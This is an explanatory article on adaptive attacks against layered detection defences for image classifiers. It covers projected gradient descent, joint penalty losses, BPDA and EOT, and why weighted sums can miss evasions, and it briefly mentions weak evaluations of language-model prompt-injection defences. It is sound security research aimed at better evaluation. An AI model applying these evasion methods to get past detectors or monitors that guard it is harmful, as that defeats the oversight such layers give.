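# Adaptive attacks against layered defences: trade-offs across detection layers and how to evaluate against them

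## Detection layers, attackers who know them, and what each side can spend

In machine-learning security, an adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the defence it will face. Developers often surround a model with several filters, in the hope that one will catch what another misses. One filter inspects the input before it reaches the model, another monitors the model's internal activity, and another checks the output. This hope is reasonable against attackers who don't know about the filters, since they would have to get past each one by luck. Attackers who do know about them try to find a single input that gets past every filter at once. The difficulty of finding such an input has proved hard to measure.

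Researchers developed most of the methods on image classifiers, programs that take an image $x$ and return a label $f(x)$. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) defines an adversarial example as an altered image $x'$ that is a small distance $\|x'-x\|$ from the original and that the classifier labels incorrectly. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a particular wrong label $t$, so that $f(x')=t$.

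Limiting an attacker to small changes to an image is meant to guarantee that a person would still see the same picture. This guarantee is crude and does not carry over to every field. Disguised malware, for example, can differ from the original by any amount as long as it still works as malware. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede that the small-change setting is a poor match for real threats. They defend it by arguing that a system that fails there will almost certainly fail in more realistic settings too.

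### Scores, thresholds and vetoes

A detector is a second component that gives each input a score $g(x)$, with higher scores for inputs that look more like attacks. The defender picks a threshold and rejects everything that scores above it. The attacker then needs an image that the classifier gets wrong and that scores below the threshold. Each further detector adds another such condition. If any layer can reject an input, the attacker has to meet all the conditions with a single image.

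In this hypothetical example, a defender adds two detectors, A and B, to a classifier and tests the system on 1,000 harmless images and 200 attempted attacks.

| Defence | Harmless images flagged | Attacks that reach their target label unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 0 | 160 of 200 (80%) |
| Classifier and A | 50 (5%) | 70 of 200 (35%) |
| Classifier and B | 50 (5%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |
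| Classifier, A and B | 90 (9%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |
| The same, with A's threshold lower | 160 (16%) | 25 of 200 (12.5%) |

The middle column gives the false positive rate, the share of harmless inputs that the defence flags. The right-hand column gives the attack success rate. Adding B to A lowers the attack success rate from 35% to 20% but nearly doubles the false positive rate, from 5% to 9%. It does not fully double because ten harmless images set off both detectors. Lowering A's threshold reduces the attack success rate further but flags many more harmless images.

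False positives can accumulate badly in real layered defences. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detection methods, including a cascade of small classifiers that accepts an image only if every classifier accepts it. The cascade's designers had reported that its first stage caught 80% of attacks with no false positives. Carlini and Wagner used a stronger attack, though not one designed to evade the detector. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the first stage caught 62% of attacks and flagged 37% of harmless images. By the end of the cascade, the false positive rate had reached 92% on MNIST and 98% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, which is too high for deployment.

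An attack success rate means little without the false positive rate beside it, since a defender can always push attack success to zero by rejecting every input. In *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) therefore fix the false positive rate first. Their measure, SR@5, is the share of targeted attacks that succeed when the detector's threshold is set to give 5% false positives. An SR@5 of 94% could mean that 94% of the images reach the target label and the detector flags none of them, or that all of them reach it and the detector flags 6%. Carlini and Wagner had suggested measuring the detection rate at a stricter 1% false positive rate. The right choice depends on how the system is used. Carlini and colleagues note that where attacks are rare and mistakes do little harm, any loss of ordinary accuracy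 may be too much.

### One step of projected gradient descent

To find an adversarial example, an attacker usually turns the search into an optimisation problem. The starting point is a loss $L(x,y)$, a number that grows as the classifier moves away from the correct label $y$. The attacker then looks for the image with the highest loss among all images close enough to the original. The standard procedure for this is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, established as a benchmark. One step looks like this:

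$$x_{i+1} = \mathrm{Proj}_B\big(x_i + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_i, y))\big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ has one entry per pixel, which shows whether brightening or darkening that pixel would raise the loss, and how sharply. Taking the sign keeps only the direction. The attack then moves each pixel in the direction given by its sign, all by the same small step size $\alpha$. The set $B$ contains all images in which no pixel differs from the original by more than a limit $\varepsilon$. If the step takes the image outside $B$, the projection $\mathrm{Proj}_B$ returns it to the nearest point in $B$.

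Take a single pixel with brightness 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1, a limit of 0.03 and a step size of 0.02, and suppose the gradient keeps pointing towards brighter. Starting from the original value, the first step moves the pixel to 0.52. The second would take it to 0.54, which is too far, so the projection sets it to 0.53. There it stays unless the gradient changes sign. The real attack does this to all pixels together, many times over, and normally starts from a random point in $B$. For a targeted attack the loss measures the distance from the wanted label $t$ instead, and the plus sign becomes a minus. (The name says "descent" although the formula climbs, because climbing the loss is the same as descending its negative.)

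Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The final loss values clustered tightly, with no outliers, so they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. They did not rule out isolated points with much higher loss, which would be hard to find this way, and they ran these experiments on classifiers without detectors. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack.

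### Two budgets

The limit $\varepsilon$ is the attacker's perturbation budget, the largest change to the input that the rules allow. The search budget is the computation, queries or human hours that the attacker may use to look for a good change within that limit.

A defender's claim should be read together with its perturbation budget, the maximum change the attacker is allowed to make. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) gives an example of a good claim: 90% accuracy against an attacker who has full access and can change each pixel by at most 0.031, or about eight levels on the usual scale of 255 brightness levels. An attacker who needs twenty levels may have learnt something useful about the system but has not refuted the claim. Against a layered defence, the attacker must fool the classifier and satisfy every detector with the same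 altered image, all within those eight levels.

Limits on search deserve much more suspicion. Athalye and colleagues argue that if an attack takes one second against one defence and ten seconds against another, the slower one is no more robust. Carlini and colleagues similarly argue that few real attackers could run 100 steps of gradient descent but not 1,000. By their figures, white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 or the larger ImageNet that change pixels by up to about eight brightness levels generally converge within 100 to 1,000 steps, while attacks without access to gradients may take more than 100,000 queries. There are outliers, including one case that needed a million steps. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) likewise puts the ceiling for a strong PGD attack in the thousands of iterations. An evaluation that stops at twenty steps may therefore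 be stopping too soon.

It is fair to object that all of modern cryptography relies on limits to the attacker's computation. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) accept this in *The Attacker Moves Second*, but argue that the scale is different. Breaking a good cipher takes more computation than anyone has, while a defence that a cluster of graphics processors can break in 24 hours offers no such protection. The number of queries to a live service is perhaps a more realistic limit, because the operator can count them and cut an account off. A defender who relies on that limit should state the number of queries as an assumption.

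### What the attacker knows

In security research, a threat model is the set of assumptions about an attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The assumptions about knowledge cause the most confusion.

A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its architecture, its thresholds, and the trained parameters of the classifier and every detector, and can compute gradients through all of it. An attacker with less knowledge may know the design, including how the defender trained the detectors, but not the resulting parameters. This attacker usually trains a substitute on similar data, attacks the substitute with full access, and tries the resulting images on the real system. A black-box attacker sees only the system's outputs. Some outputs are more useful than others, and Nasr and colleagues separate attackers who receive a score for every possible output from those who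 see only the final output.

Papers use labels for attacker knowledge inconsistently. Carlini and Wagner use "black-box" for an attacker who knows the design but not the parameters, while Carlini and colleagues use it for one who knows nothing about the model. Athalye and colleagues dropped such labels and listed what a defender might reveal or hide: architecture, weights, training algorithm, training data, randomness at test time, and query access. A layered defence needs a longer list because the attacker's knowledge can differ from layer to layer. The review *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021) accordingly treats knowledge of the classifier and knowledge of the detector separately.

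Carlini and Wagner tested how much keeping the parameters secret helps a detector that reads the classifier's inner layers. They trained two copies on separate halves of the data and attacked one. On MNIST, 84% of the adversarial examples also worked against the other copy, and allowing 28% more distortion raised this to 98%. A defence that randomly switches off parts of the network held up better. On CIFAR-10, examples that transferred between copies needed roughly four times the distortion of those that did not, although the changes remained invisible. Secrecy can force the attacker to use more distortion, but it did not stop the attack in these tests.

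Security evaluations usually assume the attacker knows the design. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, which Auguste Kerckhoffs published for cryptography in 1883, a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. One reason is that designs leak and are expensive to replace. The assumption also reduces testing, because a defence that withstands a white-box attacker also withstands weaker ones, while the reverse does not hold.

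The rule allows some secrets, but Carlini and colleagues require that they be easy to replace and impossible to extract by querying the system. An encryption key meets both conditions, as does randomness that the system draws afresh for each input. A fixed random vector added to every output fails, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. A detector's threshold seems to be a weak secret by this standard, since anyone who can observe which inputs the system rejects can start to narrow it down.

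The white-box attacker does not represent everyone who will attack a given product. A spam filter whose parameters never leave the company's servers faces weaker opponents. Testing the filter against those opponents can be sound, but it supports a narrower claim than a white-box test would.

### Static and adaptive attacks

Knowledge of the defence only matters if the attacker uses it. In a static attack, the attacker fixes the method in advance and reuses it unchanged against any defence. Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one built after the defence has been completely specified, using knowledge of that defence and limited only by the threat model. If the defender then patches the system, the old attack no longer counts as adaptive and the evaluator has to start again.

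In one case, Carlini and Wagner tested a defence that used a separate neural network to tell adversarial images from ordinary ones. The detector caught 98% of the MNIST attack images computed against the classifier alone. When they attacked the classifier and the detector together, every attack succeeded, and the average distortion rose only from 2.05 to 2.31. The detector had learnt to recognise the images that one kind of attack produces, so the attacker could evade it by producing different ones.

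Static tests are still useful because a single successful attack shows that a defence is broken, and a defence that fails needs no further examination. Passing a static test does not show that a defence works, which would require ruling out every successful attack. Carlini and colleagues call the evidence from non-adaptive tests "of very limited utility". They also report that Carlini and Wagner regretted not making clear that they had included an attacker unaware of the detector only to show that some defences failed even then.

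Tramèr and colleagues report that the share of defences that researchers evaluated against adaptive attacks rose from close to zero in 2017 to one third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. The first two figures come from small samples. Carlini and Wagner examined ten detection methods from seven papers, and Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a single conference. The trend is therefore rough, but the rise is so steep that it could hold even if the figures were considerably off.

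Adaptive evaluations became common faster than their quality improved. Tramèr and colleagues re-examined thirteen recent defences, nearly all of which had been published with an adaptive evaluation, and bypassed all of them. The researchers who proposed the defences had often reused an attack that had defeated an earlier defence, without asking what would have to change for the new one. Tramèr and colleagues suspect this was partly because papers that broke defences tended to present the final successful attack without explaining how it was developed.

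Progress on image classifiers did not carry over everywhere. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviews 183 papers on defences against backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a model during training, and lists missing adaptive evaluations among the field's gaps. For language models, *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) finds that many academic evaluations still use non-adaptive attacks. Nasr and colleagues judge language model evaluations to be worse than those of image classifiers a decade earlier, because researchers reuse fixed collections of old prompts or run generic optimisers on a small search budget. They attribute this partly to automated attacks on language models being slow, unreliable and heavy on compute, which leaves evaluators without a lightweight equivalent of PGD to start from.

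## One objective with a weighted penalty for each layer

An attacker who knows every layer has a precise problem to solve. Take an original image $x$, a target label $t$, and $k$ detectors with scores $g_1,\dots,g_k$ and thresholds $\tau_1,\dots,\tau_k$. The attacker needs an image $x'$ that satisfies

$$f(x')=t,\qquad g_j(x')\le\tau_j\ \text{ for every } j,\qquad \|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon .$$

Any image that meets all these conditions will do, and meeting one of them by a wide margin has no added benefit. Gradient descent cannot work on the problem in this form because it needs a slope to follow, and the output label has none. The label stays the same under almost every tiny change to the image and then switches abruptly.

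The perturbation budget is easy to enforce by projection at every step. Without detectors, the only hard condition left is the label, which PGD optimises for. Bryniarski and colleagues point out that a detector adds a second hard condition. Only one of the two can be the objective, and projection cannot enforce the other because the set of images that a neural network accepts is too irregular.

### From conditions to penalties

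The usual way round this is older than most detectors. Early attacks looked for the smallest change that would produce the target label, so they also had a hard constraint to deal with. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), Carlini and Wagner replaced the constraint with a function that reaches zero only when the classifier outputs the target label. They multiplied this function by a constant $c$ and added it to the size of the change. Their most effective choice was

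$$\ell(x')=\max\Big(\max_{i\neq t}Z(x')_i-Z(x')_t,\;0\Big),$$

where the logits $Z(x')_i$ are the scores that the classifier computes for each label before converting them into probabilities. If the leading label has a logit of 7 and the target label a logit of 4, then $\ell$ is 3. It falls to zero when the target catches up.

Treating every detector in the same way gives the joint loss, which the attacker minimises over all images within the perturbation budget:

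$$J(x')=L_{\text{attack}}(x')+\lambda_1L_1(x')+\dots+\lambda_kL_k(x').$$

The attack loss $L_{\text{attack}}$ is low when the classifier outputs the target label, and the penalty $L_j$ is low when detector $j$ gives a low score. The weight $\lambda_j$ sets how much the penalty counts relative to the attack loss. With $\lambda_j=2$, lowering $L_j$ by one unit reduces the objective as much as lowering $L_{\text{attack}}$ by two.

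This step has less theoretical support than its popularity suggests. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* asserts that there is always a value of $c$ for which the penalised problem has the same solution as the original. Bryniarski and colleagues reply that this guarantee covers only convex functions, which have a single valley for gradient descent to find, and neural networks are not convex. Attackers use the method because it often works in practice.

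The effect of a weight is easiest to see in the gradient,

$$\nabla J=\nabla L_{\text{attack}}+\lambda_1\nabla L_1+\dots+\lambda_k\nabla L_k .$$

Suppose brightening one pixel slightly lowers the attack loss by 3 but raises a detector's penalty by 1. With a weight of 1, brightening lowers the joint loss by 2, so the attack brightens the pixel. With a weight of 4, brightening would raise the joint loss by 1, so the attack darkens it instead. The direction switches at a weight of 3. Because PGD keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, a higher weight reverses the steps on pixels where lowering the attack loss raises the detector's penalty, but it doesn't make any step longer.

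### Raw scores, excess scores and differences of scale

The simplest penalty is the detector's raw score, $L_j=g_j(x')$. The alternative is to penalise only the excess over the threshold:

$$L_j=\max\big(g_j(x')-\tau_j,\,0\big).$$

If the detector's threshold is 0.5, both penalties push a score of 0.8 down equally hard. At 0.4 the detector already accepts the image, so the excess penalty has no gradient, but the raw penalty keeps pushing the score down. That can use up budget the attacker still needs for the classifier. Bryniarski and colleagues call this failure perturbation waste.

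An excess penalty tends to leave the image barely below the threshold, so a small error in the attacker's copy of the detector could be enough to get the image flagged. Carlini and Wagner left a margin when they attacked a detector based on kernel density. This detector flags an image if few training images with the same label produce similar activity in the classifier's last hidden layer. Their penalty fell to zero only once the image scored as more typical than half of the training images.

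Detectors may also score on different scales. If one returns a probability between 0 and 1 and another a log-likelihood in the hundreds, the second will dominate the objective if both have equal weight. An attacker can make the scores comparable at the start by dividing each score by its spread across harmless images, but the balance may still drift as the attack proceeds.

Losses built on probabilities are especially prone to drift. Carlini and Wagner explain that the best constant is roughly one divided by the size of the loss gradient. A loss built on probabilities can vary by several orders of magnitude during a search, so no single constant suits the whole search, whereas logits usually vary by about one order. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* tested the same loss formula with logits and with probabilities on 1,000 MNIST images. In the average case, the attack always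 succeeded with logits but succeeded only 44% to 74% of the time with probabilities, depending on how it kept pixels within the valid range.

Taking the sign of the gradient removes part of the scale problem. Tramèr and colleagues examined one defence whose designers had left the sign out of their PGD code. The attack succeeded 8.5% of the time with one standard loss and over 32% with another, where the usual gap is a few percentage points at most. But PGD takes the sign after adding the terms together, so the sign corrects the length of the step without preventing one term from dominating the sum.

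### Choosing the weights

A toy problem shows how much can depend on the weight. Suppose the attacker's change has two components, $u$ and $v$, and a length of at most 1, so that $u^2+v^2\le1$. The attacker achieves the goal if $u\ge0.6$ and evades the detector if $v\ge0.7$. The change $(0.7,\,0.7)$ succeeds because it meets both conditions and has a length of about 0.99.

The attacker maximises $u+\lambda v$, which is the joint loss with raw scores and the signs reversed. The best point uses the whole budget and lies in the direction $(1,\lambda)$:

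$$(u,v)=\frac{(1,\;\lambda)}{\sqrt{1+\lambda^2}} .$$

| $\lambda$ | $u$ (needs 0.6) | $v$ (needs 0.7) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.45 | Reaches the goal, but the detector catches it |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 | Succeeds |
| 1.3 | 0.61 | 0.79 | Succeeds |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.89 | Evades the detector, but misses the goal |

The weight $\lambda$ must be at least $0.7/\sqrt{0.51}$ (about 0.98) for $v$ to reach 0.7, and at most $0.8/0.6$ (about 1.33) for $u$ to stay at 0.6 or more. Outside that range, the attack fails even though the optimiser finds the true optimum of its objective.

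Penalising only the detector's shortfall removes the upper limit on the weight. The attacker now maximises $u-\lambda\max(0.7-v,\,0)$, and every weight from 0.98 upwards gives the same successful point, $u=0.71$ and $v=0.70$. If the attacker also stops rewarding $u$ beyond 0.6, any positive weight works, because the total shortfall is zero exactly where the attack succeeds. This is reliable because the toy problem is convex, but against a real network the search can get stuck before the shortfall reaches zero.

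Attackers don't know the workable range of weights in advance. Fixing a single weight takes the least computation. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) did this for 1,000 flat images that had to keep their false label under random rotation, rescaling and noise, with a weighted penalty on visible change. On average, the images showed the target label under 96.4% of the random transformations. For three-dimensional objects, which are harder, the paper tried four preset weights for each pair of object and target label.

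When there is only one weight to set, binary search takes fewer trials than a sweep because each failure shows which way to move. In the original attack on an undefended classifier, a constant that is too small leaves the label unchanged, and one that is too large changes the image more than necessary. On MNIST, constants below 0.1 rarely worked, while those above 1 always worked but made increasingly excessive changes. Carlini and Wagner therefore used 20 rounds of binary search, with 10,000 gradient steps in each, to find the smallest constant that succeeded. Software libraries adopted the procedure. The version described in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) stops if the constant passes an upper bound. *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) notes that the attack is often much slower than others and that fixing the constant speeds it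 up.

With one detector and a fixed perturbation budget, the attacker can raise the weight after being caught and lower it after missing the label, but a run that fails on both counts doesn't show which way to move it. With several detectors, the attacker can't simply bisect, because there are several weights to set. Trying $m$ values for each of $k$ weights takes $m^k$ runs, so ten values each means 10 runs for one detector, 1,000 for three and 100,000 for five. At 1,000 gradient steps per run, three detectors require a million steps per image. Most evaluators will not run that many, and a coarser grid may miss a range as narrow as the one in the toy problem.

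The defence with the missing sign applied two checks to each image. Its designers attacked it with a sum of four loss terms, only one of which had an adjustable weight. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that this term, the ordinary classification loss, would dominate and that the other three would hardly affect the result. They consider even two terms difficult to combine, and they generally advise leaving a term out unless the attack fails without it.

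To save computation, Carlini and Wagner attacked the kernel density detector in two phases. They first ran the attack on the classifier alone, then started a second search from the resulting image with the detector's penalty added. Each phase could use its own constant, so no single value had to work for both changing the label and evading the detector.

### "Detected" as an extra output class

Some attacks avoid the detector's weight by treating "detected" as one more label that the classifier might output. Carlini and Wagner did this for a classifier with $N$ labels and a detector $D$ whose score $Z_D$ is positive when it flags the image. They defined a combined function $G$:

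$$G(x)_i=\begin{cases}Z(x)_i & \text{for } i\le N,\\[2pt] (Z_D(x)+1)\cdot\max_j Z(x)_j & \text{for } i=N+1.\end{cases}$$

Suppose the classifier's largest logit is 6 and belongs to the target label. If the detector's score is 0.5, the extra class has a logit of $1.5\times6=9$, so the combined output is "detected". If the score is $-0.5$, the extra class has a logit of 3, so the output is the target label. This relies on the largest logit being positive. The attacker can then run an ordinary targeted attack on $G$. Because the target label's logit must exceed those of all other classes, including "detected", an attack that succeeds against $G$ succeeds against both the classifier and the detector.

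Carlini and Wagner say they chose this form because the multiplication keeps the extra class on the same scale as the other logits. The detector's score can still cause a scale problem. When they tried the same construction on a detector that switches off random parts of the classifier and flags an image if the predictions disagree, the detector still caught 60% of the attack images. That detector computes its score from probabilities, so no good constant was available. A stack could have one extra class per detector, but the scale of each detector's score would need the same attention.

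### Layers without a usable gradient

All of this assumes the attacker can differentiate every layer. Some layers round, compress or sort their input, and these operations have derivatives that are zero or undefined. Athalye and colleagues introduced Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) for these cases. The attack runs the real layer to compute the output and substitutes a smooth approximation only to compute the gradient.

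A layer that rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth turns both 0.52 and 0.54 into 0.5, so its true gradient there is zero. BPDA takes the gradient at the rounded image and applies it to the original pixel as if the rounding had changed nothing. If the gradient points towards a brighter pixel, the pixel moves from 0.52 to 0.54 and then to 0.56, which rounds to 0.6 and changes the classifier's input. The steps are inexact, so the attack often needs more of them.

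One defence that Athalye and colleagues broke this way replaces each brightness value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its designers' own attack, built for this encoding, left the classifier with 50% accuracy when each pixel could change by at most 0.031. BPDA replaced each jump with a smooth ramp and reduced accuracy to 0%. The approximation has to be used only for computing gradients. Using it for the output as well made the attack many times weaker against this defence and useless against another.

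An attacker facing a detector with a yes-or-no verdict can usually avoid using BPDA at the threshold by working with the score behind the verdict. BPDA becomes necessary when a step inside the detector has no gradient. It is also common where gradients exist but take too much computation. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) covers defences that clean an image with a diffusion model, which removes noise in many small steps. Differentiating through all the steps takes a lot of time and memory, so the paper's BPDA attack treats the whole cleaning process as if it returned its input unchanged. The quality of such a test depends on how close the cleaned image is to the input.

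Randomised layers need a different remedy. If a layer draws new random values for each input, the gradient from one draw may be a poor guide to the next. Expectation over Transformation, or EOT, averages the gradient over $n$ draws $r_1,\dots,r_n$:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_r\big[L_r(x)\big]\approx\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_xL_{r_i}(x).$$

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues developed expectation over transformation (EOT) to fool classifiers from many viewpoints. They printed a plastic turtle whose surface pattern made a classifier output "rifle" in 82 of 100 photographs and "turtle" in 2. EOT's averaging also works against defences that make random choices. One such defence resized and padded each image at random. Its designers had dismissed an attack over a large number of these choices as computationally impossible, and their own strongest attack left the classifier with 32.8% accuracy. EOT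 reduced accuracy to zero, even when Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the defended classifier got the image wrong in all ten trials.

If a layer is both random and non-differentiable, the attacker combines the two methods. Tramèr and colleagues did this against ME-Net, a defence that deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image from the rest. BPDA alone reduced accuracy to 35%, and also averaging 40 gradients per step reduced it to 15%.

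Averaging will probably help less when the gradients from different draws have little in common. In *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples*, Adam, Duvenaud and colleagues (2018) placed noise filters at three points in a small MNIST classifier, and the defence could switch each filter on or off at random. Images optimised against all three filters succeeded 97.7% of the time with all three on, 95.9% with the first and third on, and 0.3% with only the third on. Across arrangements, the similarity of the gradients predicted these transfer rates almost perfectly. This is a reasonable argument for randomness, but the attack targeted one fixed arrangement, whereas an attacker using EOT would have averaged over all eight.

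Averaging also doesn't fix a badly chosen loss. Tramèr and colleagues describe a detector that adds noise to an image and flags it if the logits shift too much. Its designers had attacked it using PGD with EOT, which averages over the noise, with little success. Averaging made the images resistant to noise, but PGD also made the classifier abnormally confident, which the detector flagged. Tramèr and colleagues instead matched the logits to those of an ordinary image from another class. The version of the detector with a single noise source then caught 17% of attacks, and it caught none once they averaged the new loss over the noise.

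### The study of ten detectors

Bryniarski and colleagues cite Carlini and Wagner's study of ten detectors as the source of the joint loss against a detector. Carlini and Wagner first ran a strong attack that ignored the detector, and this alone showed that six of the ten were much less effective than their designers had believed. They then wrote a loss for the particular defence and used it in a white-box attack.

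All the attacks were targeted. They minimised the size of the change to the input instead of working within a fixed budget, so a useful detector would increase the average distortion.

| Detector | Dataset | Average distortion without the detector | Average distortion when evading it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra "adversarial" class trained into the classifier | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Separate detection network | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.31 |
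| Detection network reading inner layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 |
| Kernel density | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 |
| Disagreement under random switching-off | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.68 |

The extra-class function $G$ defeated the detection networks in the second and third rows, and the excess penalty defeated the kernel density detector. For the last detector, Carlini and Wagner abandoned $G$ after its attacks were detected 60% of the time. They instead sampled a set of networks with different parts switched off and averaged the attack loss over them, which is effectively EOT. This attack succeeded 98% of the time.

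Some of the detectors could be evaded without a penalty. One defence blurred each image before classifying it. Carlini and Wagner treated the blur as an extra first layer of the network, and their attack needed no more distortion than it did without the blur. Another detector relied on statistical differences at the borders of MNIST images, where ordinary images are nearly always blank and attacks had left faint marks. An attack restricted to changes that avoided those differences evaded it.

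The two defences that most increased the required distortion deserve more credit than the overall verdict on the ten might suggest. At a distortion of 3.81, people begin to notice that something is wrong with the digit. But the kernel density detector was useless on CIFAR-10, where 80% of attack images scored as more typical than the originals. The random switching-off raised the required distortion there about fivefold, to 1.1, which is still invisible. Carlini and Wagner call it the only defence of the ten that they had not completely broken.

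Measuring average distortion also favours the attacker. The study counts a rise from 2.05 to 3.81 as a successful evasion, but many of those images would have exceeded a fixed budget of 3. Each tailored attack had to evade only one detector. The study is good evidence that an attacker can include one detector in the objective, but it did not test an objective with penalties for several separately built detectors, where the weights have to balance the layers against one another as well as against the classifier.

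## Why a weighted sum can miss an attack that exists

When a joint attack on a classifier and a detector fails, either no image within the perturbation budget fools both, or such an image exists and the search missed it. A defender who presents the failure as evidence of security assumes that no such image exists. This is risky if the attack minimised a weighted sum of the two losses, because that sum can lead the search away from images that would have succeeded.

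### Perturbation waste

Bryniarski and colleagues define perturbation waste for an attack that has to meet two conditions, $c_1(x')\le0$ and $c_2(x')\le0$. An image has perturbation waste if, for some margin $\alpha>0$,

$$c_1(x')<-\alpha\quad\text{and}\quad c_2(x')>0 .$$

Such an image meets one condition with room to spare and fails the other. The roles of $c_1$ and $c_2$ can be swapped.

Suppose a detector has a threshold of 0.5 and an image scores 0.1, leaving 0.4 to spare, but the target label still trails the leading label by 2 logits. If every pixel has already moved as far as the budget allows, the attack can only close that gap by undoing changes that lowered the detector's score. The opposite case, in which the target label leads by 10 logits but the detector flags the image with a score of 0.6, is equally wasteful.

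Waste is a good reason to doubt the result of a failed attack. It does not prove that a better image exists, since there may be no way to trade the surplus on one condition for progress on the other. Waste is also easy to check for, because the evaluator only has to record by how much each failed image met or missed each condition.

### A perfect optimiser can still fail

Suppose only three images lie within the perturbation budget and the attacker can evaluate all of them, which rules out search errors. Success requires the attack loss and the detector loss to both be at most 7.

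| Image | Attack loss | Detector loss | Joint loss, $\lambda=0.5$ | Joint loss, $\lambda=1$ | Joint loss, $\lambda=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| B | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 18 |

Only C succeeds. C has a lower joint loss than A only if $6+6\lambda < 10\lambda$, which requires a weight above 1.5, and a lower joint loss than B only if $6+6\lambda < 10$, which requires a weight below 0.67. No weight meets both conditions. With equal weights, C has the highest joint loss of the three.

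The weighted sum gives a failed attack a better value than a successful one, so neither trying more weights nor using a better optimiser would help. In a consistent loss, a better value always means a stronger attack, and the weighted sum does not meet this condition.

On a plot of attack loss against detector loss, all points with the same joint loss lie on a straight line, and $\lambda$ sets its slope. Minimising the joint loss means sliding this line towards the origin and choosing the last image it touches. The midpoint between A and B is (5, 5). C is farther from the origin, at (6, 6), so whatever the slope, the line passes C before it reaches at least one of A and B. If C had losses of (4, 4), any weight between 0.67 and 1.5 would select it.

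This gap could not arise if the losses were convex, because averaging A and B pixel by pixel would then give an image for which both losses are at most 5. That image would also be within the budget, as is the average of any two images within the budget. With neural networks, averaging two adversarial images may give an image for which both losses are high.

Penalties that count only the excess over the limit of 7 fix this example. The losses become (0, 3) for A, (3, 0) for B and (0, 0) for C, so any positive weight selects C. If the attacker keeps the raw attack loss and uses an excess penalty only for the detector, any weight above 2 selects C. An attacker who could compare all the images would therefore find C easily, but real attackers can't do that and have to move from one image to the next in small steps.

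### One weight for a whole search

Bryniarski and colleagues also note that when an attack searches in small steps, the weight has to work at the start of the search as well as at the end, and the gradients at those two points can be quite different. In the worst case, no single weight suits both.

Suppose the search can only move back and forth along one route, and moves whenever a neighbouring image has a lower joint loss. To succeed, an image must have an attack loss of at most 5 and a detector score of at most 4.

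| Step | Attack loss | Detector score | Joint loss, $\lambda=0.5$ | Joint loss, $\lambda=2.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| 1 | 11 | 1 | 11.5 | 13.5 |
| 2 | 10 | 2 | 11 | 15 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 7.5 | 13.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 13 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 3.5 | 13.5 |

Step 4 is the only successful image. With a weight of 0.5, the search passes through it and ends at step 5, where the detector flags the image. With a weight of 2.5, the search would stay at step 4 if it got there, since both neighbours are worse, but it never leaves step 0. The search ends in detection for every weight below 1 and stays at step 0 for every weight above 1.

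The attacker could find the attack by starting with a weight of 0.5 and raising it to 2.5 after step 3, or by testing every image along the route instead of only the last one. An excess penalty would also work here with any weight above 2, because the penalty is zero until the detector's score passes 4. It would be less reliable if the route to the target label ran through images that the detector rejects, because a high weight could then turn the search back before it reached acceptable images beyond them.

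Gradients in real detectors can change this much during an attack. *A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) proposes a detector that combines two scores. One, the recovery score, measures how badly small networks trained on harmless images reconstruct the classifier's inner layers from its last one. Yun and colleagues measured the cosine of the angle between the gradient that fools the classifier and the gradient that lowers this score. The cosine is 1 when the two gradients point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposed.

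On clean images, the median cosine between the two gradients was −0.031, so they were nearly orthogonal. On images from successful 50-step PGD attacks, the median was −0.762, and the cosine was negative for 99.8% of the images. By that point, changes that helped against the classifier nearly always hurt against the detector.

Some arithmetic shows what this does to the choice of weight. Let $c$ be the cosine and let $r=\lambda\|\nabla g\|/\|\nabla L\|$ be the detector's weight after allowing for the lengths of the gradients. A small step against $\nabla L+\lambda\nabla g$ lowers the attack loss only if $1+rc>0$, and lowers the detector's score only if $r+c>0$. When $c$ is negative, both fall only if

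$$|c|<r<\frac{1}{|c|}.$$

At a cosine of −0.031, anything from 0.03 to 32 will do. At −0.762, the range shrinks to between 0.76 and 1.31.

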